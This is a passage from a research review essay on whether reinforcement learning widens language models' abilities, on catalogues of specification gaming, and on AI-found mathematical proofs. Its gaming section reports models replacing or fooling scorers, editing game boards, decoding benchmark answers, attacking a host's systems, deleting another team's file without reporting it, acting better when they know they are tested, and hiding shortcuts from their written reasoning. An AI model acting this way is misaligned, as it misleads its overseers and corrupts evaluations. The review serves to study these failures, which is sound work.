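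This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. A likely first step may lead only to unlikely continuations, and a method that weighs whole solutions takes that into account. Calculating the new probabilities exactly is infeasible, because it would require summing over every possible text. The method instead starts with a draft, cuts it at some point and has a model rewrite everything after the cut. It accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours drafts with a high probability under the base model, then repeats. A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), improves the method by cutting where the next token is most uncertain, since the solution is more likely to branch there.

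Karan and Du report that their sampler matches a state-of-the-art RL method on single attempts (pass@1) and sometimes beats it. This is good evidence that much of the gain in pass@1 needs no knowledge beyond the base model's, because the sampler receives none. Wu and colleagues cite other researchers' findings that reinforcement learning can raise scores even when the rewards are noisy or spurious, which also suggests this. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the sampler and the trained model find the same solutions.

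Raising the probabilities to the fourth power also strongly favours familiar solutions. In the earlier example, a standard method was 90 times as likely as an unusual one. If each method consisted of a single text, the fourth power would make the standard one about 66 million times as likely. The technique's strong results suggest that, on these benchmarks, the solutions to which the base model gives the highest probability are usually correct.

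### Longer and broader training

According to Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single field, such as mathematics, and had ended before the model could properly explore. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. Its developers reported new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

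Wu and colleagues' measurements support part of this. On three tasks (a pattern puzzle, a planning puzzle and the colouring of graphs with 20 points), ProRL stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts. Of the 48 problems that the second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics. This makes sense if the base model's training included a lot of mathematics but few such puzzles, leaving more for reinforcement learning to add. But the same model also lost 113 problems outside mathematics. Prolonged training thus expanded the range of problems the model could solve on selected tasks but narrowed it overall.

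The comparison can't show whether resetting the reference policy was responsible. ProRL also changed the range of tasks, the length of training and several details of the algorithm, and Wu and colleagues evaluated only the finished models.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A language model can rule out many of those numbers, so its guesses should be right more often. When k is large, a base model may therefore seem to solve problems whose answers it has only guessed.

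To correct for this, Wen and colleagues introduced *CoT-Pass@K* (CoT stands for chain of thought), which counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and the version trained with DAPO. They used a smaller language model, with 8 billion parameters, to judge each piece of reasoning several times, and read some of the disputed cases themselves.

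The base model caught up with the trained model under the ordinary measure, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised its solutions. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, whose physics problems and free-form answers differ from DAPO's training problems.

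These results weaken the case that the base model can already solve everything, at least on AIME, but they depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly accepts even a small share of bad solutions, a model given a thousand attempts will be credited with solving many problems it did not solve. A judge that rejects valid but untidy reasoning will penalise the base model more than the RL-trained one. When Yue and colleagues read solutions themselves, they found valid ones from the base model for most of the hard problems they checked, though they examined a smaller model and only a handful of AIME problems.

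Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, since a program has to pass its tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its base model at large k on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Wu and colleagues counted twice as many losses as gains for the same model, but over a much wider range of tasks. Both findings can be true if training expanded the range of problems the model could solve in competitive programming but reduced it elsewhere.

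### Agents that search for information

A model can use tools to get information that repeated sampling alone would never supply. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", for example, the model must search for the film to learn the director's name before it can search for the director. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore varied both the number of attempts, $k$, and the number of searches allowed in each, $T$. They call the resulting measure PASS@(k,T).

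They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, half of which required such dependent searches. One copy learned through GRPO and the other by imitating expert searches. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Each attempt allowed up to five searches, except on the mathematics problems, which allowed none.

| Problems | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
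|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On dependent searches, the usual pattern reversed. The base model scored 36.3% on a single attempt, compared with 33.5% for the RL-trained model, but the RL-trained model took the lead at about four attempts and was four percentage points ahead at 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

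The numbers are too small to establish this. The four-point lead consists of five questions gained and one lost. If all six differences were due to chance, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training did not cover, the same model gained three problems and lost three. The contrast with imitation is stronger, since the RL-trained model alone solved nine of the dependent questions and the imitator alone solved one. But this partly reflects how much the imitator lost.

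Zhai and colleagues also found little sign of new strategies. Neither the base model nor the RL-trained model benefited much from more than two searches. The base model gave higher probability to the trained model's search queries than to its reasoning about the results, so training seems to have mainly changed how the agent used them. Zhai and colleagues describe the change as a reweighting of the base model's existing strategies. In their account, a model can solve new problems this way because some strategies that were rare before training lead to a correct answer more often.

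### New solutions without new ideas

Even if a model clearly solved a wider set of problems after training, this would not prove that it had learned a new idea. For example, if a base model completes a ten-step proof once in ten billion attempts, completing it regularly after training would count as a new ability, even though the model had only become more reliable at ten standard steps.

The test can also err in the opposite direction, by missing a change in strategy. A base model might solve a problem by trying every case, while the trained model uses a short argument that the base model never produces. The test would record no change because both models solved the problem. Researchers therefore have to compare the solutions, because lists of solved problems can't establish whether a model's strategies have stayed the same.

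### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to doing so on a large scale. It compares 20 released RL-trained models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with their base models on physics and mathematics. Each model had eight attempts per problem and a limit on answer length. The paper divides every change in pass@1 into three parts. *Finishing* comes from answering within the limit, and *reliability* comes from being right more often once finished. *Reach* is the trained model's success on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's success on problems where the trained model did the same. The subtraction matters because either model will often fail all eight attempts at a problem it can solve.

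Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. If none of the 19.5-point gain comes from reach, 16.5 points come from finishing and 3 from reliability. The higher score would then mostly reflect the model learning to stop in time, rather than better reasoning.

When answers were limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing the answer accounted for 82% of the measured change. The base models often needed only more tokens. On the problems where the trained models had gained most from finishing at the tighter limit, they scored 68% and the base models scored 44%. The base models scored 80% on these problems when they could use up to 64,000 tokens. For the 16 models whose base versions already finished at the length used in training, the gain in physics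 came mostly from reliability.

Reach was never more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets, and averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The base model received 56 more attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. In 22 of the other 34 cases, the difference between the models disappeared when both answered again. Nine more differed only in the form of the answer, and three held up. Reading the remaining 23 cases turned up two more, for a total of five out of 144, or 3.5%.

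Yang then looked for new steps within the solutions. In 28 problems that the trained models solved more often, language models reading the solutions identified 26 steps that made the difference between a right and a wrong solution. All 26 also appeared in the base models' attempts. In 17 cases, the base model had written the step in a wrong solution but had not carried it through. This supports the view that training made the models better at using steps they already had. However, the evidence relies on language models' reading, and no person checked whether the matching steps were the same.

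The method may understate reach in some cases. The main physics set contains only problems that another base model could sometimes solve. On a harder set without this filter, Yang found that two models trained with hints or partial solutions had 19 clear wins on problems their base models always got wrong, and 13 of those wins held up. Yang's definition also excludes any problem on which the base model left an attempt unfinished. Counting such problems as unsolved would raise the reach of ProRL's second version in physics to 6.7 points.

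A bigger limitation for the question of human data is that the 20 trained models came from only seven base models, all of which had already learned to reason at length, largely from reasoning written by other models, including DeepSeek-R1 in some cases. If reinforcement learning had led DeepSeek-R1 to strategies that are rare in human text, the base models trained on its reasoning could have learned them too, and those strategies would be part of the starting point in Yang's comparison. So although a further round of reinforcement learning seldom took the trained models beyond their base models, the results don't show how far the base models had already moved from human text. Yue and colleagues' mathematics results are more informative on that point, because their training started directly from pretrained models.

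Four of the five models with 7 billion parameters or more had greater reach in physics than any smaller model. Variation in answer form accounts for part of this difference, and Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with scale. Companies seldom release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't run the same test on those models.

### Comparing strategies directly

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, compared the strategies models used instead of the problems they solved. They recorded the internal activity of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters as the models solved mathematics problems, and grouped solutions with similar activity. They then merged groups that followed the same general procedure, which left seven candidate strategies. They kept a candidate only if the model reliably used it when instructed to, but not when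 given a similar instruction without the strategy. Five passed: breaking a problem into steps, setting up equations, applying a known formula, working backward from the answer, and considering what would change if one condition were different.

The models mostly used a single strategy on any one problem, even when it failed. In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the task is to find the chance that the sum is even. When the model applied a formula, it counted only the case where both people pick 2 and left out pairs of odd primes, which also have an even sum. It got the right answer when it broke the problem into steps.

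Such cases were common. On problems where every initial attempt had failed, the model solved more when told to use the best alternative strategy than when given the same number of extra attempts without guidance. Cui and colleagues chose the best alternative after seeing the results, which exaggerates the benefit. They also designed a training method that provides a fairer test. It spends some attempts on each strategy and teaches the model to use the successful ones without being told. On new problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row, the model trained this way solved 26%, compared with 17% for a model trained using GRPO with the same number of training attempts. Of the solutions found with the new method, 73% used a strategy other than the one the base model had favoured for that problem.

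A long run of failures is thus weak evidence that a base model lacks a suitable strategy, since the model may keep using another one. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make this worse. As GRPO proceeded, the models began to use some strategies without instruction, but other strategies, which they had not adopted, became hard to obtain even on request. When a model stops solving a problem during training, it may therefore have lost a whole approach.

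All five strategies appear in ordinary mathematics teaching, so a model that switches among them is still using methods that people recognise. However, the study could not have detected a departure from those methods, because Cui and colleagues fixed their groups before reinforcement learning began and assigned every later solution to one of them. A strategy that the base model had never used would have counted as one of the old ones.

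## Catalogues and case reports of specification gaming

Reports of specification gaming can include methods that nobody listed in advance, unlike Cui and colleagues' fixed list of strategies. Each describes a system that earned its reward in a way its designers had not intended and often had not thought of.

An exploit therefore shows what a system finds when the reward differs from the designer's intention. It doesn't show that the strategy was new to people. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares the behaviour to that of a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark, a strategy that teachers don't intend but already know about.

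If a human-data prior keeps planners near familiar strategies, language models should mostly cheat in ways people already know, while systems that learned without human data should find stranger exploits. The case reports can be used to roughly test both predictions.

### How researchers compiled the older catalogues

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early collection. In digital evolution, a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps those that score well on a *fitness function*, a measure chosen by the researcher. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

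Only some of the stories are about gaming. Lehman and colleagues sorted them into four groups: fitness functions that failed to capture what the researcher wanted, bugs that evolution exploited, solutions better than the researcher had thought possible, and solutions that resembled those of living things.

Krakovna and colleagues built their catalogue in a similar way, merging earlier lists with examples that other researchers sent in. By 2020 it had about 60 examples.

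Collections like these show that something can happen but not how often, because nobody submitted the runs that went as planned. Thirty-two stories are consistent with gaming in half of all experiments or in one in ten thousand. The selection also favours odd cases. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and stress that it is subjective. An exploit that surprised one researcher might have been obvious to a colleague who knew the simulator better. Lehman and colleagues also warn that readers who already know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

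### Exploits found without human data

None of the systems in the following cases had a policy learned by predicting what people do.

In the video game CoastRunners, an agent was meant to win a boat race but received reward for collecting power-ups along the course. It learned to drive in circles collecting them and never finished the race. A simulated body that was supposed to learn to walk instead learned to slide along the ground by exploiting a bug in the physics simulator. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a catalogue published by MIRI, retells both cases from Krakovna and colleagues' list.

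A robot arm was supposed to stack one toy brick on another, but its reward depended on the height of the first brick's bottom face. The arm turned the brick over, which raised that face without any stacking. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* asked why the arm had not placed the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have scored higher. The commenter guessed that just turning it over was an easier improvement to find. If so, the higher-scoring exploit was hard for the arm to find, as legitimate solutions can be in reinforcement learning.

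A fourth story comes from a 1997 university class in which students' programs competed at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program that had evolved through trial and error began to win by placing a piece very far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the distant piece, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

Human judgement can also introduce flaws into the reward. One simulated claw had to grasp a ball, and a person watching through a camera decided whether it had succeeded. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. People supplied the reward but never showed the claw how to move.

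These systems found their exploits through blind trial and error. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, points out that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played. The agent could not have known that it was cheating, whereas language models usually can tell when they are.

### Language models and their graders

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several programming tasks on which OpenAI's model o3 tampered with the scoring instead of solving the problem. When asked to write a fast numerical routine, o3 produced code that looked up the correct answer the scorer had already calculated. The code also interfered with the timing, so the routine appeared to take almost no time. On another task, o3 redefined "equal" so that any comparison with the right answer succeeded. On a third,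 it replaced the scorer with a version that always reported success.

METR estimated that an early version of o3 did something of this kind in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it appeared in every run. METR suggests that the model could see the whole scoring function on these tasks, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to try. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

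Board games produced similar results. Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. In the study's revised figures, cited in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), o3 tampered with the game in 88% of runs and never won normally, while the earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. One method was to edit the file that stored the board. In a tic-tac-toe version, *Winning at All Cost* (2025) found that models most often altered the stored board, for example by removing the opponent's pieces or giving themselves an extra turn. Some changed the rules, and some, especially o3-mini, tried to replace the opponent's program with a weaker one. When told not to lose, models often quit the game.

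The cases from 2026 involve more steps. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched for the encoded answers online and tried to decode them. Anthropic found two successful attempts and 16 failures. In June, the coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair real software. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix. In July, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find the answers to a test. Rogero's catalogue includes all three cases. Like the earlier catalogues, it selects for striking cases, but it also reports contrary results.

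### Would a human programmer know the trick?

None of these sources sorted its cases by whether people already knew the method. The table's last column is an editorial judgement based on the published descriptions, and another reader could reasonably disagree with some entries.

| Exploit | Policy learned from human data? | Would a human programmer know the trick? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat circles to collect power-ups | No | Yes, video-game players do this for points |
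| Simulated body slides by means of a physics bug | No | The general idea, but probably not this movement |
| Robot turns a brick over to raise its bottom face | No | Yes, once they had read the reward |
| Five-in-a-row player makes its opponents run out of memory | No | Yes, as a standard way to crash a program |
| o3 replaces the scorer | Yes | Yes, programmers replace functions this way when testing software |
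| o3 returns the scorer's own answer | Yes | Yes, though finding it takes specialist knowledge |
| Models edit the stored board | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 identifies its test and tries to decode the answers | Yes | Each step, but few would think of the whole plan |
| Opus 4.8 retrieves a published fix | Yes | Yes, programmers do it every day |

The first expectation holds up fairly well, because the language models' tricks are nearly all familiar. The second does not, because most of the exploits found without human data are familiar too, at least as types. As with AlphaZero's openings, familiarity is therefore weak evidence that a system inherited an exploit from people. For example, if a program stores its opponent's board in limited memory, any search that tries enough distant moves can discover the weakness.

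The two kinds of system also acted in different environments, which weakens the comparison. The older systems mostly acted in simulated physics, where a bug can permit movements no animal makes. Language models mostly act on files and programs that people wrote, where the available tricks use tools that programmers made. Researchers would have to give both kinds of system the same flawed task to separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the environment.

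The human-data prior may still help a system find exploits much faster, because it supplies knowledge of how software, tests and graders work. An agent that typed random characters would almost never write a program that replaces its scorer, but a language model trained on a vast amount of code has a realistic chance of writing one from the start.

Cursor's result shows that gaming can stay very close to human work. A model that retrieves a programmer's published fix, instead of working out a repair as the task required, still submits a human solution. It would look like an ideal imitator if it were judged only by its final code.

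Human data also doesn't guarantee that a model will use an expert's method. Rogero cites a 2018 study of image classifiers trained on labelled chest X-rays, without any reinforcement learning, to detect pneumonia. The classifiers relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A radiologist would not diagnose a patient that way, although a statistician would recognise the shortcut immediately.

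### People know these tricks but seldom use them

METR also had people attempt its tasks and paid them more for better scores. It knows of only one instance of a person cheating the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR saw on rare occasions. It concedes that people might have behaved more like the models without these easier options.

On this evidence, the models and the people differ much more in how often they use a trick than in whether they know it. If people cheat on a task in 1% of attempts and a model cheats in 80%, the KL divergence of the model's policy from theirs on that choice is about 3.2 nats, which is large even though both understand the same two options.

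People can also disapprove of a strategy that is familiar to them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. People who have worked with shared storage will recognize this mistake.

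But odd behavior can be harmless. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, a habit that few people would have predicted but that did little damage. OpenAI traced it to a reward model that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality and gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Later models trained on some of those answers, which strengthened the habit.

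### Does reinforcement learning make gaming more common?

Catalogues seldom show how a model behaved before reward training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes that comparison for four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first with reinforcement learning on tasks that included mathematics and code.

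The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. The following four examples all involve misconduct that office workers would recognise. In one, a customer-service agent had to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but could raise its average rating by not sending it to angry customers. In another, a sales agent short of its quota could record an invalid sale. An email assistant could advise its user to ignore a message recommending a rival assistant. In a data-entry task, one file was empty, and the model could invent a summary of the missing article.

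The second model gamed the task more often in every pair, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings. It rose by 301% in the coding settings but by only 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that much of the models' training took place in coding environments, where they may have learned similar exploits.

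The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already been trained on reasoning written by two RL-trained models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. That model may have picked up some of their behaviors before its own reinforcement learning began. Yang's comparison of released models did not rule out this possibility either.

This is much better evidence than a list of striking cases, but the increase does not measure only the models' tendency to game tasks. Some of the first models struggled with the harder settings, especially data entry, and a model that can't make progress on a task can't game it. The training also differed from pair to pair, and for one pair it included another method besides reinforcement learning.

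Letting a model reason more had a weaker effect. Every model tested at both high and low reasoning effort gamed the tasks more often overall at high effort, but the margins of error overlapped in three of six cases, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting. Two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no written reasoning. Longer reasoning gives a planner more chances both to find an exploit and to reject it.

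OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, fine-tuned o3 on different assumptions about what users wanted and what the grader would reward. According to Rogero's summary, o3 favoured what the grader would reward over people's instructions, and did so more as training progressed. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. The model therefore seems to weigh the likely result of gaming, since a habit copied from text without regard to the situation would not depend on such beliefs. People also weigh likely results, so it is hard to say whether the model learned to do this from them.

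Anthropic's November 2025 study examined models that had learned to cheat in the kind of environments Anthropic uses for production training. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that exploiting the task was acceptable worked better, though researchers do not fully understand why.

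The human-data prior may help explain this. In human writing, characters who cheat often also lie and sabotage, so rewarding a model for cheating may strengthen that whole type of character, as Anthropic's persona selection model would predict. Permission would weaken the link, because a character who has permission is not cheating. If that is right, human data helped spread the misconduct, and a small change in what the model was rewarded for had effects far beyond the task. A KL penalty would be a poor safeguard here, because the prior already includes such conduct.

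### Why published rates disagree

Gray Swan published results for many current models in December 2026. It ran each through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports these rates of reward hacking:

| Model | Developer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
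| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All five models were first trained on enormous amounts of human text, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. A human-data prior is evidently compatible with both rates, and later training probably accounts for much of the difference. In the cybersecurity tests described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. AISI similarly concludes that training methods, including those meant to make models behave well, substantially shape the behaviour. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried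 to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases.

The same model can also score very differently on different tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan measured 4.1% for both. On one task from that benchmark, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The findings are tentative, according to peralice, but if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, a low measured rate may not carry over to ordinary use.

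METR added warnings to the prompt for one task and ran o3 20 times with each. The model planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, chance could easily account for the differences, but none of the warnings came close to stopping the behavior.

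Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports larger effects. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives rates on tasks that had no legitimate solution.

| Tasks | Instruction | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding | Warning against exploits | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Operating a computer's screen | Neutral | 13.3% | 24.0% |
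| Operating a computer's screen | Warning against exploits | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The newer model gamed the tasks less often and responded better to warnings. These rates are weak evidence of how models behave in everyday work, where most tasks can be done honestly, because an exploit is the only way to score on an impossible task, as it was in the chess games against Stockfish.

Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how many hours they would take a skilled person. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. Cheating could also distort pass@k comparisons between base models and their trained versions. If a checking program accepts an exploit,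 it counts the problem as newly solved, so exploits could be mistaken for a wider range of abilities.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many of these cases were discovered because the models wrote down what they were doing. OpenAI checked o3's reasoning on a sample of METR's past tasks, and METR found that the written reasoning closely matched the exploits o3 described in its output. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark in which models gave an explicit rationale for 72% of exploits, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

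In AISI's tests, models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI used another model to look for cheating and treats its results as lower bounds. METR's detection methods also missed cases. When it tried two of them on the same runs by an older Claude model, one found three exploits and the other found four, with only two in common.

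Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

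Judged by its reasoning alone, the model seemed to be returning to the intended method, but its solutions suggested that it was moving further away. Visible reasoning can therefore understate how far a model has departed from what its designers intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made them disappear in the first run.

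## Observations of recent models' proofs, play and written reasoning

Outsiders don have the base models needed for pass@k comparisons of the strongest systems of 2026, so they have little to go on besides the systems' solutions and written reasoning. Both need reading, because Google's accidental penalty kept a model's shortcuts out of its written reasoning but not out of its solutions. Specialists have read some of the proofs, and researchers have recorded how slightly older models play against opponents. These observations can show whether people recognise a strategy, but they are much less informative about how likely it was under the base model.

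### A counterexample in the plane

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A well-chosen square grid gives somewhat more than $n$ pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, the number stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, with separate comments from nine mathematicians. OpenAI solicited the paper, according to Scientific American, though some of the comments are unenthusiastic.

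Erdős's grid uses numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways. In a large grid, a central point has 8 others at distance √5, 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1105. The numbers under the roots are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17, and multiplying by a new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the count. The grid can then be shrunk to make the chosen distance 1. Each added prime also makes the original distance longer, which requires a larger grid, so the count grows slowly with the size of the grid.

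Number theorists treat the grid points as *Gaussian integers*, numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, since it equals $(2+i)(2-i)$. In larger number systems, of higher *degree*, a single prime can break into many more factors. Erdős used more and more primes in one fixed number system, whereas the model fixed the primes, used larger and larger number systems, and projected the resulting high-dimensional patterns onto the plane. In one case worked out by Alon and colleagues, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since studied the size of the exponent in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

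The specialists recognised most of the proof's ingredients. A counting step resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. The endless sequences of number systems come from a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, and coding theorists had already built codes from them. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to control the way primes factor in such sequences, more strongly than the model's proof needed. Alon and colleagues say the novelty lies in letting the degree grow without limit in this problem and in the two lemmas that make this work. Arul Shankar considers the proof extremely ingenious and also calls it very "human".

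### Why people had missed it

Sawin explains why an expert might have begun this approach and abandoned it. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another number system, keep it fixed and take larger and larger regions of it. Every choice gives Erdős's own bound, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited degree. He had thought of raising the degree, but found the prospect "very scary" because such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail. In the search terms used earlier, the idea had a low prior among experts, and a first look also lowered its estimated value.

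Most people had not looked for a counterexample because they thought Erdős was right. The model's written reasoning consisted largely of attempts to build one. Shankar reports that it ran quickly through ideas from many fields and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. This approach was unusual for the problem, but mathematicians already know how to use it. It is unknown whether the model's willingness to try to disprove the conjecture came from human text or from later training.

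Timothy Gowers proposes measuring how far a proof lies from existing knowledge by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. His first hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample. Choosing between two options takes one bit, but Gowers counts this hint as more because it was so unexpected. If experts had given the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, for instance, learning that it was false would convey 4.3 bits. Later hints would be to generalise the existing construction and to raise the degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks the full series would be fairly short, and shorter than for Guth and Katz's celebrated solution of a related problem about distances, which used several surprising ideas. He stresses that this is a hunch, and he bets that AI will soon solve problems that are harder to explain away.

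The model produced the mathematics in one attempt with very little human guidance, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. The nine mathematicians simplified the argument. Sawin noticed that one prime is enough where the model had used many. The model had also chosen a slightly more awkward type of number system, and gave little explanation for this in its written reasoning.

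Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had asked the same experts a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. Nobody can run that experiment now, and Tsimerman warns that finished proofs always look easier than they were. Wood also points out that a published success leaves out the times AI systems claimed proofs and were wrong. Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems. As a result, a list of solved problems will over-represent those with short solutions made of known parts, even if the models can do other things.

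### The Riemann hypothesis

The selection worry applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who notes that people had named the hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, which also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions.

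Computers were able to confirm that the proof is correct long before people could judge how familiar its approach is. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran four machine checks, including one with an independently written checker, and none found an error. These checks don't require a person to follow the argument. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still incomplete. It derives the hypothesis from an inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that the guide does not prove.

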